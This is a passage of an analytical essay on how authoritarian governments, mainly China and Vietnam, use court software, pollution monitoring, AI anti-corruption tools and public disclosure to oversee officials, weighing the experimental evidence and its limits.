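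Efficiency figures don't measure fairness either. At 744 cases a year, a judge finishes about three every working day. A litigant might benefit from a quicker decision, or lose because the judge had no time to question the draft. To assess fairness, researchers could ask independent judges to review a random sample of decisions without telling them which ones involved AI. Counting successful appeals would be less reliable, because the appeal judges may use the same system and find the same draft persuasive.

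The Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into its national case-handling platform. By 21 September 2026, it was testing them in 23 courts in 11 provinces and planned to extend them gradually nationwide, according to Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a report by a Guizhou television channel. Officials from 20 countries, including Vietnam, Singapore and Brazil, had visited Shenzhen to study the system.

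### Checking local rules against national law

China also checks whether its laws are consistent with one another, through a system called recording and review (*beian shencha*). It begins with *beian*, the same kind of filing that AI companies complete. A local legislature that passes a regulation must file it within 30 days with the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Staff of the committee's Legislative Affairs Commission then check it for conflicts with the constitution or national law.

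They also look for conflicts with major national policies and reforms, so a local regulation can fail the review without breaking any law. According to NPC Observer's *Toward a More Rigorous Mechanism for Resolving Legislative Conflicts*, the commission usually starts with an informal approach, such as a phone call, which settles the vast majority of cases. If it doesn't, the commission can issue a written opinion. The Standing Committee can also annul the regulation, but by 2024 it had never done so.

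Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation. Since December 2023, a court that doubts whether a regulation is lawful has been able to report it to the Supreme People's Court, which decides whether to request a review. Citizens can also request a review, but a successful request may not help them. After traffic police in Hangzhou seized Pan Hongbin's electric bike, Pan challenged the city regulation they had relied on. The national legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission found it unlawful, and the city repealed the provision. By then Pan had lost in court. The courts refused to reopen the case because the repeal was not retroactive, and Pan never received compensation.

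Pan's complaint helped the national legislature control Hangzhou and probably helped later cyclists, which shows that a consistency check can succeed without helping the person who asked for it.

Officials examine thousands of local provisions by hand each year, so researchers have built a data set of 6,995 annotated provisions to help automate the work. It pairs local provisions with higher laws and classifies conflicts by whether they concern responsibilities, conditions, sanctions or definitions. For example, if national law capped a fine at 1,000 yuan and a city imposed 5,000, the conflict would concern sanctions. Legal experts also wrote a minimal correction for each conflicting provision.

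Liu and Tan (2026), in *TypedCSIP*, trained a model on these corrections as well as on the labels. It scored about one percentage point higher than the best earlier single model at identifying conflicts and their types, which they call a modest gain. The test was easier than it might seem because, for 452 of the 696 test items, the training data already contained an item with the same higher law and the same correction. However, the improvement held up on the other 244.

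The test also differs from real legislation in that 82% of its items contain a conflict. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 real provisions contain one, and the software catches 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 provisions and wrongly flag 990, so 11 out of 12 alerts would be false. Officials could still save time by reading the 1,080 flagged provisions instead of all 10,000, but they couldn't simply trust the software.

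### Fewer judgments for the public

For several years, the Supreme People's Court encouraged outsiders to compare judgments too. In 2014 it required courts to post most of their decisions on a public website, China Judgments Online, although no outside law required it to do so. Liebman, Stern and colleagues explain in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* that the court's leaders saw publication as a way to curb misconduct by lower judges, standardise outcomes and improve the courts' reputation. Lawyers also found it easier to base arguments on earlier cases. The digitised judgments later helped courts build the software that now guides and monitors judges.

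The number of judgments that courts published then fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023, according to Zhang (2024), *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop in judgments*. In December 2023, a leaked document showed that the Supreme People's Court had told courts nationwide to upload all their judgments to a new internal database. The database opened in January 2024, and only court staff can search it.

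On 22 December 2023, shortly after the leak, the court defended itself in a statement that Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023) translated. It gave three reasons for publishing less:

- **The website was hard to use.** It had no keywords or summaries, and judgments from more than 3,500 courts applied the law differently to similar questions.
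- **Publication harmed people and businesses.** Employers had rejected applicants who had been in labour disputes, and companies had trouble getting loans after their lawsuits appeared online.
- **Companies and criminals were copying judgments in bulk.** Some sold the data, and others used it for extortion.

The second reason is serious because a worker who sues over unpaid wages shouldn't have to give up future jobs. But courts could reduce the harm by removing more names and personal details, without withholding the whole judgment. The first reason is weaker. A poor search page is a reason to improve the page, and if courts are applying the law differently to similar questions, the public has more reason to read their judgments.

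The court wants to use the internal database differently, to find false lawsuits, guide policy and analyse economic and social trends. It also wants to look for suspicious links between lawyers who win cases and particular courts or judges. This could expose corruption, which defendants and honest lawyers would welcome. But journalists and scholars can run the same kind of check only on the judgments that courts choose to publish.

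The court also created a public database of cases to guide judges and lawyers, and it reviews and approves each case before adding it. This should make the cases easier to use, but it also gives the court more control over which ones are available for comparison. In the theft example, a lawyer who can see only approved cases may never learn that many thieves got 12 months.

After an outcry, the court promised in January 2024 to publish more, including all rulings that could educate the public or serve as a warning. Uploads recovered to 9.7 million in 2024 and 11 million in 2025, according to Yicai. The 2025 total was still 57% of the 2020 figure.

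### Deleted and missing judgments

Courts also removed judgments they had already published. Liebman and colleagues had a copy of all 42 million cases published between January 2014 and early September 2018, so they could see which criminal cases later disappeared. In *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, Wu and Yang put the number that disappeared between 2020 and 2021 at more than 600,000.

Censorship of political cases explains only some of the deletions. Officials also seem to have worried about copycat crimes, the image of the courts and other state institutions, and evidence of social problems. Liebman and colleagues describe a "sensitivity contagion", in which a few sensitive cases lead officials to remove every case about the same crime. Most of the removed cases were routine. The researchers conclude that the decisions were often reactive and ad hoc, but that together they changed how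 Chinese courts and society appeared to the public.

The deletions look ad hoc, so it is hard to treat them as evidence of a single plan to hide something. They still make it harder to check whether courts treat people equally. If officials have removed all cases about one crime, researchers can't compare sentences for it, whatever the officials' reason.

Counting judgments that courts never published is hard because China doesn't systematically release totals for each court. Wu and Yang's team estimated the totals from the serial numbers that courts give their cases. Statisticians in the Second World War used the same idea to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. Suppose a court has published nine judgments from one year, and the highest case number among them is 180. The nine numbers divide the sequence into gaps that average about 20, so there is probably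 another gap of about that size after 180. The estimated total is 180 + 180 ÷ 9 − 1, or 199 cases. By this estimate, the court has published about 4.5% of its judgments from that year.

The team applied this method to more than 140 million judgments from 3,638 courts. When they checked 110 of the estimates against court reports and internal statistics, the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. The method works best when the published cases are scattered through the year. If a court withheld everything after October, the highest published case number would be too low and the court would look more open than it was.

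Between 2013 and 2018, courts published about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases. Privacy explains part of the gap for civil cases, since the rules exclude most divorces and mediated settlements. Administrative cases often involve citizens suing the government, and Wu and Yang suspect that political sensitivity kept some of them offline. Courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published much less than courts on the coast. The share of cases available to the public fell sharply from 2021.

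Courts face few consequences for withholding a judgment. When they do, they are supposed to post the case number and a reason, but Liebman and colleagues found only one provincial high court, Jilin's, that did so consistently. The rules set no penalty for courts that don't comply. In Yibin, meanwhile, the internal platform records when a court leader ignores an alert.

### Local favouritism and obedience to superiors

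Uniformity can protect people who have no influence with the local court. If a factory owner is friendly with the court's president, a worker suing the factory is better off when higher courts can spot an unusual decision. Software can also protect defendants. Shanghai's 206 System, which the city's high court developed with the technology company iFlytek, checks whether police and prosecutors have submitted every required item. This would make a missing document easier to notice, but a complete file can still contain a forged confession. A Shanghai police officer's 2019 claim that the system made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence is therefore hard to believe.

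Research on the 2015 reforms gives this argument some support. Papagianneas cites studies finding that the reforms made judges more independent of court leaders and substantially reduced opportunities for corruption. But those studies concern judges' lifelong responsibility for their decisions and the recording of interventions, so they don't show that sentence alerts have the same effect. The alerts may even work against the reforms by giving judges a new reason to consult their leaders.

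Critics worry that judges will stop thinking for themselves. A judge who departs from the average has to write a justification, persuade a superior and remain responsible for the decision for life, while one who follows it has much less to explain. Luo argues that judges start with the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it, which makes appeals less meaningful. People with unusual cases have the most to lose, such as a thief whose circumstances fit none of the categories.

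There is also a limit to how much uniformity the government wants. The platforms in Yibin and Jiangxi hold judges to standard procedures in ordinary cases, but identify politically sensitive ones so that leaders can step in. Papagianneas sees this as a way for the Party to intervene when its interests are at stake while leaving most disputes to the law. The software may therefore protect a tenant suing a landlord from local favouritism, but it may also alert leaders when a group of villagers sues the county over their land.

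Both arguments can be right about different cases. The evidence for greater control is somewhat stronger, because the platforms' rules give superiors more information and more ways to intervene. Evidence for fairer treatment would have to come from outcomes, which nobody has measured well.

Litigants would have a stronger claim to protection if they could see the alerts too. A defence lawyer who knew that a 20-month sentence was 2.7 standard deviations above the average could use that in an appeal. In the systems that Luo and Papagianneas describe, the alerts go to judges and their superiors, so the lawyer has to reconstruct the comparison from whatever judgments are still public. Courts may not accept even a good reconstruction. The Supreme People's Court has acknowledged complaints from lawyers that courts in different regions don't accept search reports based on its own website.

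## Monitoring local officials in China

The best evidence that disclosure can help an authoritarian government control its subordinates comes from research on air and water pollution in China, and very little of that research concerns AI. Pollution suits this research because scientists can measure it without relying on the officials responsible for it. In some studies, researchers also chose at random which cities or rivers to expose to scrutiny, so they could separate the effect of disclosure from other differences between places.

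The central government had made air quality one of the targets that affected local officials' promotion. But it relied on the same officials to report local air pollution, so they had a strong reason to cheat.

### Air monitors that report straight to Beijing

City environmental bureaus used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. An official who wanted a better figure could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Public doubts grew after 2008, when the US Embassy in Beijing began to tweet hourly readings that were typically higher than the official ones.

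Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the country's monitoring stations to a network that sends readings to Beijing in real time and publishes them every hour, so both the central government and the public can see them. If nearby stations report inconsistent figures, the system alerts the central government, which can investigate. Like the sentencing alerts in Chinese courts, this system checks for consistency, but it compares physical measurements instead of judgments.

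*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the switch to automated monitoring to find out how much pollution local officials had been hiding. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities and focused on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide. The stations measured PM10 with the same equipment before and after automation, so new instruments can't explain a sudden change in the readings.

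The researchers used regression discontinuity, which tests for a jump at a known date. For each station, they could estimate the trends in readings before and after automation, then measure the gap between the two on the day of the switch. Weather and seasons also affect air quality, but there is no reason for them to make it worse on the day a city connects its monitors to Beijing. If a station's readings suddenly go from 65 to 100, somebody was probably lowering them before. The comparison covers 654 stations, so a few odd ones are unlikely to have produced the result.

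Reported PM10 rose by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after automation. By this estimate, local reports had left out about a third of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues also reconstructed the earlier levels from satellite and weather data, which gave a lower estimate of about 22%.

The air doesn't seem to have become dirtier. Neither satellite measurements nor American monitors in five Chinese cities showed a jump at the time of automation. Many cities automated on 1 January, when winter pollution is bad, so the researchers adjusted for the season and the weather. They also compared cities that automated at the start of 2013 with cities that had not yet automated. Over the following year, reported PM10 in the automated cities was roughly 24% to 32% higher than expected from this comparison.

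Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis and got the same results, which also held when they changed the weather data and the statistical adjustments. They found a jump in the satellite measure in one part of the sample, but it was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample.

Cheating varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 with enough data for separate estimates, 33 showed statistically clear underreporting, which was more common in poorer and more polluted cities. Officials also seem to have concentrated on PM10, the number their superiors cared about. It determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

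Once residents had the new information, their online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 28%, according to Garnache and colleagues' summary of the published results. These searches are good predictors of purchases, so people had probably been protecting themselves too little before. But the government publicised air pollution more at the same time, and Greenstone and colleagues could not separate the effect of the publicity from that of the readings.

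The study shows that automation made the figures more accurate, which gave the central government more control over its officials and residents more reliable warnings. It doesn't test whether the monitors made the air cleaner.

### A public rating of 50 cities

Some monitoring is harder to automate. Chinese cities must publish their responses to complaints, their assessments of new projects and records of polluting companies' violations. To check whether a city has done so, somebody has to read its website, which takes about a week of work.

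The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a Chinese non-governmental group founded by the former journalist Ma Jun, scores cities out of 100 on how well they disclose pollution information. A city that fully complies with national rules gets 60 points, and it can earn the other 40 by making the information easy to access and understand. A heavily polluted city can therefore score well if it publishes everything.

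*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of publishing this score. The researchers grouped 50 cities that IPE had not rated before into pairs with similar starting scores, then randomly chose one city from each pair. IPE published the scores of these 25 cities, and the researchers sent the reports to the cities' environmental bureaus. The researchers scored the other 25 in secret. The table shows the average scores.

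| Cities | Before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score published | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Score kept secret | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Estimated effect of publication | – | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The effects differ slightly from what the averages imply because of rounding. The first-year effect is statistically strong. The second-year effect is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Both groups improved, probably because the central government was tightening its requirements. Even after two years, the average rated city scored below the 60 points that full compliance would earn.

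The researchers chose cities they expected to respond, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. But unrated cities improved almost as much as rated ones when another city in their province was rated. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, so the experiment probably understates the effect in the cities it studied.

The public hardly seemed to notice the ratings. Anderson and colleagues counted social media posts and news stories that mentioned pollution or transparency, and most of the counts did not differ between the groups. Posts containing the word "pollution" became less common in rated cities. There was weak evidence that residents there sent more petitions to their environmental bureaus.

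The researchers also interviewed 20 local officials. None described significant public pressure to disclose, but all described instructions from above. The researchers conclude that the rating worked mainly by making it easier for higher levels of government to check on cities. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only five of the ten officials interviewed in rated cities had heard of the rating.

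### Why cheaper checking matters

Anderson and colleagues support this explanation with a simple model. A local government decides whether to break a rule, and the central government decides whether to check. Each check lowers the central government's payoff by *c*. Each violation lowers it by δ through public discontent, and catching the violation recovers a share *e* of that loss.

If local governments break the rule with probability *p*, a check recovers *e*δ*p* on average. The centre gains from checking only if this exceeds *c*, the cost of a check. Local governments can therefore break the rule until the centre would just break even by checking, at *p* = *c* ÷ (*e*δ). If a check costs 2, a violation costs 10 and catching it recovers half the loss, they break the rule 40% of the time. If an outside group does some of the work, reducing the cost of a check to 1, they break it 20% of the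 time.

Heavier punishment does not reduce violations in this model, because the centre responds by checking less often. This differs from the earlier deterrence calculation, where the chance of detection stayed fixed. Real governments probably fall between these two cases, since they can't adjust their inspections perfectly.

The model also suggests that the centre might tolerate a group like IPE because the group saves it money, and the experiment showed little sign that the ratings caused unrest. That tolerance has limits. One local group that used IPE's method told the researchers that the government had cancelled the group's plan for thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water. Another said that a local government had sued it to stop the ratings, while the provincial environmental bureau still encouraged its work.

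### Whether the air became cleaner

A city could publish more information without reducing pollution, so a follow-up study examined the same 50 cities up to 2020. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) found that PM10 fell by 9.1% and finer particles (PM2.5) by 9.6% in the rated cities relative to the unrated ones. The result also held in satellite data, which local officials can't alter.

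Inspections seem to have contributed to the cleaner air. Rated cities carried out about 90% more of them than unrated cities. Major industrial polluters in the rated cities also broke emissions limits on about 37% fewer days, although this estimate is imprecise. The improvement came mostly from companies that had often broken the limits before. Using earlier research on pollution and mortality, the researchers calculate that the cleaner air prevented about 2,000 deaths a year in the 25 rated cities.

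This is a large effect for a rise of about seven points in a score for what cities put on their websites. The random assignment makes it hard to dismiss, but the researchers had not anticipated most of these measurements when they registered the original experiment, which left them more freedom in choosing what to analyse. The inspection records also begin in 2017, so they can't show whether the two groups carried out similar numbers of inspections before the rating.

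### Telling the government or telling the public

Both officials and residents could see IPE's ratings, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the two audiences. *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action* (Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, 2021) reports an experiment that could separate them. It took place in Jiangsu, an industrial province with many small urban waterways that the government officially describes as "black and smelly" and has ordered local officials to clean up.

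Local reports about these waterways were unreliable too. At the start of the study, 91% of the waterways failed the official standards. Higher authorities inspected them only occasionally, and the national network of continuous monitors did not cover them.

The researchers randomly chose 80 of 160 waterways for volunteers to test. Twice a month for 15 months, residents measured the water with inexpensive kits and sent the results to a local environmental group. The researchers also randomised who would see the results:

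| Who received the results | Waterways |
|---|---|
| Government only | 20 |
| Public only | 20 |
| Government and public | 40 |
| Nobody, because volunteers did not test the water | 80 |

Reports for the government went to county, city and provincial authorities every quarter, so local officials knew that their superiors had the same figures. Volunteers also put up eight to ten posters near each waterway to inform the public. Professional laboratories tested the water before and after, so the main result didn't depend on the volunteers' kits.

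Sending reports to the government reduced pollution by an average of 19%. The data are reasonably compatible with reductions from 1% to 37% (the 95% confidence interval), so the reports probably helped, but it's unclear how much. The improvement was greatest in the most polluted waterways.

The posters had no detectable effect on water quality, littering or residents' complaints to officials, but few people seem to have noticed them. About 11% of residents near waterways with posters said they learned about water quality from community notices, compared with 12% near waterways without volunteers or posters. People scanned the codes on the posters only about nine times per waterway. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what residents would do if they knew the results, and it doesn't show that public disclosure is ineffective in an authoritarian state.

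The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect from the posters. It could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or larger, and the estimated effect of the government reports was 0.17. The researchers might easily have missed an effect of that size from the posters, so detecting an effect from the reports but not the posters does not prove that the two effects differ.

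### When a public complaint helps

A later experiment, reported in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), found that public attention can make a large difference. It covered 24,620 major polluting plants whose emissions the government monitors automatically. Regulators and the public could already see the readings in real time, but more than a third of the plants broke the limits in 2019, so the government was failing to act on information it had.

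For eight months, volunteers complained when randomly chosen plants broke the limits. Some complained privately to the regulator or the company, and others complained to the regulator publicly on Weibo. The private complaints reduced later violations by about 25%, while public complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by more than 60%.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues also added ten "likes" and ten "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which normally got fewer than one of each. This made regulators nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. The likes and shares gave no new information about the pollution, but they probably made ignoring the complaint look riskier.

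These results suggest that an authoritarian government may need more than upward disclosure. A superior may receive accurate information and do nothing, and a visible complaint can push officials to act. But the public didn't punish companies directly. The complaints worked through regulators, in a policy area where the central government had encouraged people to complain.

### What officials leave out

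The air monitors and the volunteers both bypassed the officials whose performance was in question. Most information in a large government passes through such officials, who can withhold it. Pan and Chen's study of leaked emails from one prefecture found that officials there forwarded less than a third of complaints about government wrongdoing to the province.

The prefecture was also less likely to send the province complaints about counties whose officials had worked with prefectural leaders or came from the same place. A provincial leader who relied on these reports could end up disciplining officials without these connections and leaving the better-connected ones alone.

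According to Stanford News, Pan and Chen concluded that officials in the prefecture were systematically concealing wrongdoing by holding complaints back. They used the emails and the original complaints to check whether officials had instead thought the complaints were unreliable, based on hearsay or too minor to pass on. The emails cover only one prefecture, so they don't show how common this is across China.

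This kind of concealment is hard to punish because everything in a report can be true. Provincial officials who receive ten genuine complaints about schools and pollution have no obvious reason to suspect that an eleventh, about embezzlement, is missing. By contrast, a gap in the readings from an automated air monitor is easy to spot.

Even with direct measurement, officials can limit their improvements to what the instruments record. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt cite research finding that most improvements in Chinese water quality happen upstream of monitoring stations. A station's readings reflect pollution from factories just upstream but not from those just downstream. The central government may therefore receive accurate figures that make the river as a whole look cleaner than it is.

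### The anti-corruption system that some counties switched off

China has also used AI to look for corrupt officials directly. In *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, Stephen Chen (2019) described Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Party's disciplinary bodies. It could compare records from more than 150 protected government databases to look for signs such as an unusual rise in an official's savings or a government contract bid in a relative's name.

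The system alerted the authorities when it calculated that the chance of corruption was above a set level. It could also compare sources to detect invented data. For example, if a village had received money for a road, the system could check satellite images to see whether the road existed.

Zero Trust had reportedly caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment, and some went to prison. The total doesn't show how well the system worked, because ordinary investigators might have caught many of the same people. The article also gives an estimate of more than 1.4 million Party members and government employees disciplined nationwide over the same period. Zero Trust's share is about 0.6%, from places that make up about 1% of China's area. The comparison is very rough, since these places were mostly poor and isolated and may have had few officials,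 but it gives no clear sign that the system found unusually many offenders. There are no published figures on how many honest officials it flagged.

The developers limited the trial to 30 counties and cities, partly to avoid resistance from powerful officials, but they still met resistance. A disciplinary official in Xiushui county told Stephen Chen that no government officials there were willing to provide data, but that they usually did after "a bit of pressure". Researchers on the project said that Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua had switched the system off. An official in Ningxiang, which still used it, said his agency was under "enormous pressure".

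Corrupt officials may have shut the system down because it was catching them, but the evidence is thin. The account of the shutdowns comes from unnamed researchers, and the local governments didn't respond to questions. Officials also had reasonable objections. No law authorised the system to search sensitive databases, and one researcher acknowledged that it was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions.

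The central government ordered cities to automate their air monitors by fixed deadlines, and the readings went straight to Beijing. Zero Trust, by contrast, depended on local governments to provide the data and keep the system running, even though their own officials were among its targets.

*AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Party's top disciplinary commission endorsed wider use of AI and big data against corruption. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes official guidelines on using AI to check public contracts, and a case in Zhejiang province where AI flagged suspicious bidding on several public projects. Investigators then detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state-owned assets who had taken bribes to help pay off the bid reviewers. The case shows that such software can provide a useful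 lead, but state television chose to publicise it, and one success doesn't show how often the software is wrong.

### From air pollution to algorithms

The pollution studies support the claim that an authoritarian government can control its subordinates better when it gets information they can't easily alter. They give weaker support to algorithm registers, because an algorithm is much harder to measure than air pollution. PM10 has a standard unit, and two good instruments in the same place should give similar readings, but whether a chatbot's answer about history is acceptable depends on who is judging it.

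Researchers could expose false air-quality readings because they could check them against independent satellite data. The CAC's test accounts provide a similar check on a chatbot's answers, but not on the training data that a company lists in its filing.

The air also stays the same whoever measures it, but an AI company can change its model after officials have tested it, or could in principle give the test accounts a more cautious version. An automatic monitor for chatbots would have to send the regulator samples of real conversations. This would make it harder for companies to mislead officials, but it would also let officials read what users had typed, whereas an air monitor records nothing about the people nearby.

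Comparing similar systems would also be less useful for AI than for air monitoring. Two neighbouring air monitors should give similar readings, so a large difference suggests a fault or tampering. Two chatbots may give different answers because their developers trained them differently, even if neither company has hidden anything.

The city ratings are easier to apply to AI because they measured whether officials had published what the rules required. Researchers could do the same for China's AI services by checking which filings are out of date, since few developers seem to update them when they release a new model. They could then publish the results for a randomly chosen half of the companies. If those companies went on to update their filings more often than the rest, publishing the results would have improved compliance.

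Transparency wouldn't necessarily make AI services safer. Liu, Buntaine and colleagues expect it to work best where both the public and the government want the problem solved, as they did with air pollution. Chinese leaders clearly want to control what chatbots say about politics, but they may put less effort into finding out whether chatbots give bad medical advice.

Registers also create numbers that local officials want to improve, as the subsidies for filing models show. Officials who understated PM10 had a similar reason to care more about the reported figure than about the pollution it was supposed to measure.

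The closest equivalent to an air monitor may be a record of the harm an algorithm causes. For delivery platforms, injury claims in the national insurance scheme could provide that record. Riders have a financial reason to file claims, so it would be harder for a platform to hide injuries than to write a reassuring description of its algorithm. Some injuries would still go unreported, especially if riders feared losing orders after making a claim.

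## Vietnam's assembly experiment and the risks of public disclosure for autocrats

Authoritarian leaders can also learn about failing officials by letting others question them. Vietnam is a one-party state, but twice a year delegates to its National Assembly spend two days questioning government ministers. In one session, a delegate told the information minister that phone companies often charged customers the wrong amount and that customers had no way to prove it. When the delegate raised the problem a second time, the minister admitted having no information about it and asked the other delegates for details.

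In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested what happens to this kind of questioning when the public can easily see what each delegate says.

### Putting 144 delegates online

The researchers left out members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, and randomly chose 144 of the other delegates. Another 318 served as the comparison group. VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, gave each of the 144 a web page and introduced two of them a day from January to May 2010. These introductions drew 1.3 million page views.

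When the June session began, the newspaper hand-delivered a letter to each of the 144 delegates, telling them that their page had a large audience. It also added a scorecard to each page and updated it daily. The scorecard counted the delegate's speeches, questions and critical questions, and compared them with those of the most active, average and least active delegates.

The assembly already published transcripts, but as Word files of 200 pages or more. The researchers and several assistants needed over a month to count what each delegate had said. The experiment therefore made public information easier to use, much as a searchable register can, rather than revealing secrets.

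Malesky and colleagues counted the questions each delegate asked ministers and calculated the share that criticised the government. They also counted speeches in debates on new laws, which are safer because delegates comment on a draft rather than a minister's performance. They compared each delegate's questions with those the same delegate had asked in earlier sessions.

### Fewer questions where more people were online

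On average, the web pages had no detectable effect on questions, criticism or speeches. Most delegates could hardly have spoken less, since only about a third spoke in earlier question sessions, and only a third of those who spoke criticised top leaders.

The researchers then tested whether the effect depended on internet access, because more people could read the pages in some provinces than in others. The number of internet subscriptions per 100 residents ranged from 0.22 in rural Thai Binh to 8.63 in Hanoi, and averaged about 1.3. The table shows the differences between delegates with a page and similar delegates without one, as estimated from the fullest statistical model.

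| Subscriptions per 100 residents | Change in questions asked | Change in critical share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| 1.4 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −4.7 |
| 8 | −1.2 | −12.1 |

The apparent fall in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City is large, but the average delegate asked only 0.37 questions in that session, so the estimate probably depends on a few active delegates in the big cities. The effect was smaller but still negative when the baseline was all five earlier sessions instead of only the most recent one.

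By contrast, in provinces with more internet access, delegates with a page made more speeches in debates on new laws, a safe form of participation, than delegates without one. The researchers lacked a full set of earlier debate transcripts, so they could compare the two groups only within one session.

The World Bank economist James Anderson objects to the study's conclusion in *Sunshine works* (2013). He points out that more than 80% of delegates came from places where the same model predicts a positive, though not statistically significant, effect of transparency. Delegates in better-connected provinces also tended to be more critical in general. Anderson adds that the two groups already differed before the experiment.

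Anderson is right that the results don't show that publicity silenced the assembly as a whole. The experiment randomised the web pages but not internet access, so the big cities might have differed for another reason. For example, Malesky and colleagues suggest that party leaders in those provinces have better prospects of national office and may keep their delegates quiet to protect those prospects. They found a similar pattern when they replaced internet access with the share of residents who lived in cities or had been to college, but those shares are also high in the big cities. The evidence that publicity silenced delegates is therefore suggestive, and it applies to a minority of them.

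### Why a visible delegate might say less

Malesky and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at whom the delegates are trying to please. Vietnamese voters choose between candidates, but officials decide who can stand and in which district. Delegates therefore speak mainly to the leadership, while the public watches.

Leaders have good reason to welcome criticism in a contained setting, because it warns them about problems that could later cause unrest. The same criticism in front of a large audience shows that the political elite is divided. A cautious delegate with a popular web page might therefore stop embarrassing ministers and comment diligently on a food safety bill instead. The delegate would still look hard-working to the public, but ministers would hear less about problems such as phone bills.

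But the experiment did not measure what the leadership knew. Some delegates may have taken their complaints to ministers in private, which would preserve some of the information. However, private complaints favour delegates who already know a minister, and they are easier for the minister to ignore.

Publicity doesn't have this effect on every legislature. *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* compared American states as they adopted open-meeting laws or exempted their legislatures from them, and found negligible effects on polarisation and on how much legislatures got done, although state lawmakers often say these laws prevent compromise. Voters can remove these lawmakers, and no single party decides who may stand for election.

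### What happened to the delegates' careers

At the next election, in 2011, delegates with a page were 9.5 percentage points less likely to be renominated than those without one. Only 36% of all delegates were renominated. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between 5% and 10% of the time. Delegates with a page had won an average of 71% of the vote in 2007, compared with 73.5% for the others, so they may already have been weaker candidates.

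Voters don't seem to have punished the delegates exposed to publicity. Turnout, spoiled ballots and confidence in the assembly were about the same in their districts as in other districts. If publicity did cause delegates to lose their seats, it probably did so mainly through the officials who control nominations.

Officials also appear to have punished delegates who kept asking questions in public. Each question was associated with a vote share about 5 points higher among winning candidates without a page, but not among those with one. For delegates with a page, each question was also associated with a drop of nearly 5 points in the chance of promotion, from about 22%, and with a harder district at the election.

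These career results are the weakest part of the study, and Malesky and colleagues advise caution about them. The researchers ran 36 statistical models on the election and its aftermath, so a few results could be due to chance. The delegates also knew about their web pages when they chose how many questions to ask, and those who kept asking questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

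### When publication is worth the risk to a ruler

The Vietnamese experiment concerns what publicity does to the people who supply information. A ruler also has to consider what readers will do with it. Suppose that publishing some fact gives the ruler extra control over officials worth *G*. Publication also raises the probability of unrest by Δ*p*, and unrest would cost the ruler *L*. The ruler gains from publishing only if:

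*G* > Δ*p* × *L*

Suppose publishing information gives a ruler extra control worth 10 units, and unrest would do 500 units of harm. If publishing raises the probability of unrest by one percentage point, the expected harm is 5 units, so the ruler gains by publishing. If it raises the probability by three points, the expected harm is 15 units, and the ruler does better to keep the information inside the government.

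*G* includes only the extra control a ruler gains by publishing information instead of just reading it in private. It may have been close to zero in the Chinese waterway experiment, where only the reports to officials had a detectable effect. It can be negative if publicity makes people such as the Vietnamese delegates less candid. China's top court now collects every judgment internally while publishing fewer of them, which is consistent with the condition if *G* is small or Δ*p* is large.

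Political economists have studied the same trade-off for the press. A ruler who wants to know which officials are failing could ask a secret service, but its agents may collude with the officials they watch, and preventing this is expensive. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, an early version of a paper by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, treats free media as the alternative. Journalists gather information from many places and are harder for one official to capture, but their reports might help citizens coordinate against the ruler.

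This theory predicts that oil makes dictators less tolerant of journalists. A ruler without oil needs competent officials to keep the economy productive, so *G* is high. A ruler with oil has less need for competent officials, but an uprising is just as dangerous. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, found that the media are less free in oil-rich economies, especially under non-democratic governments. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries can't explain the result. This supports the theory but doesn't show why rulers restricted the media.

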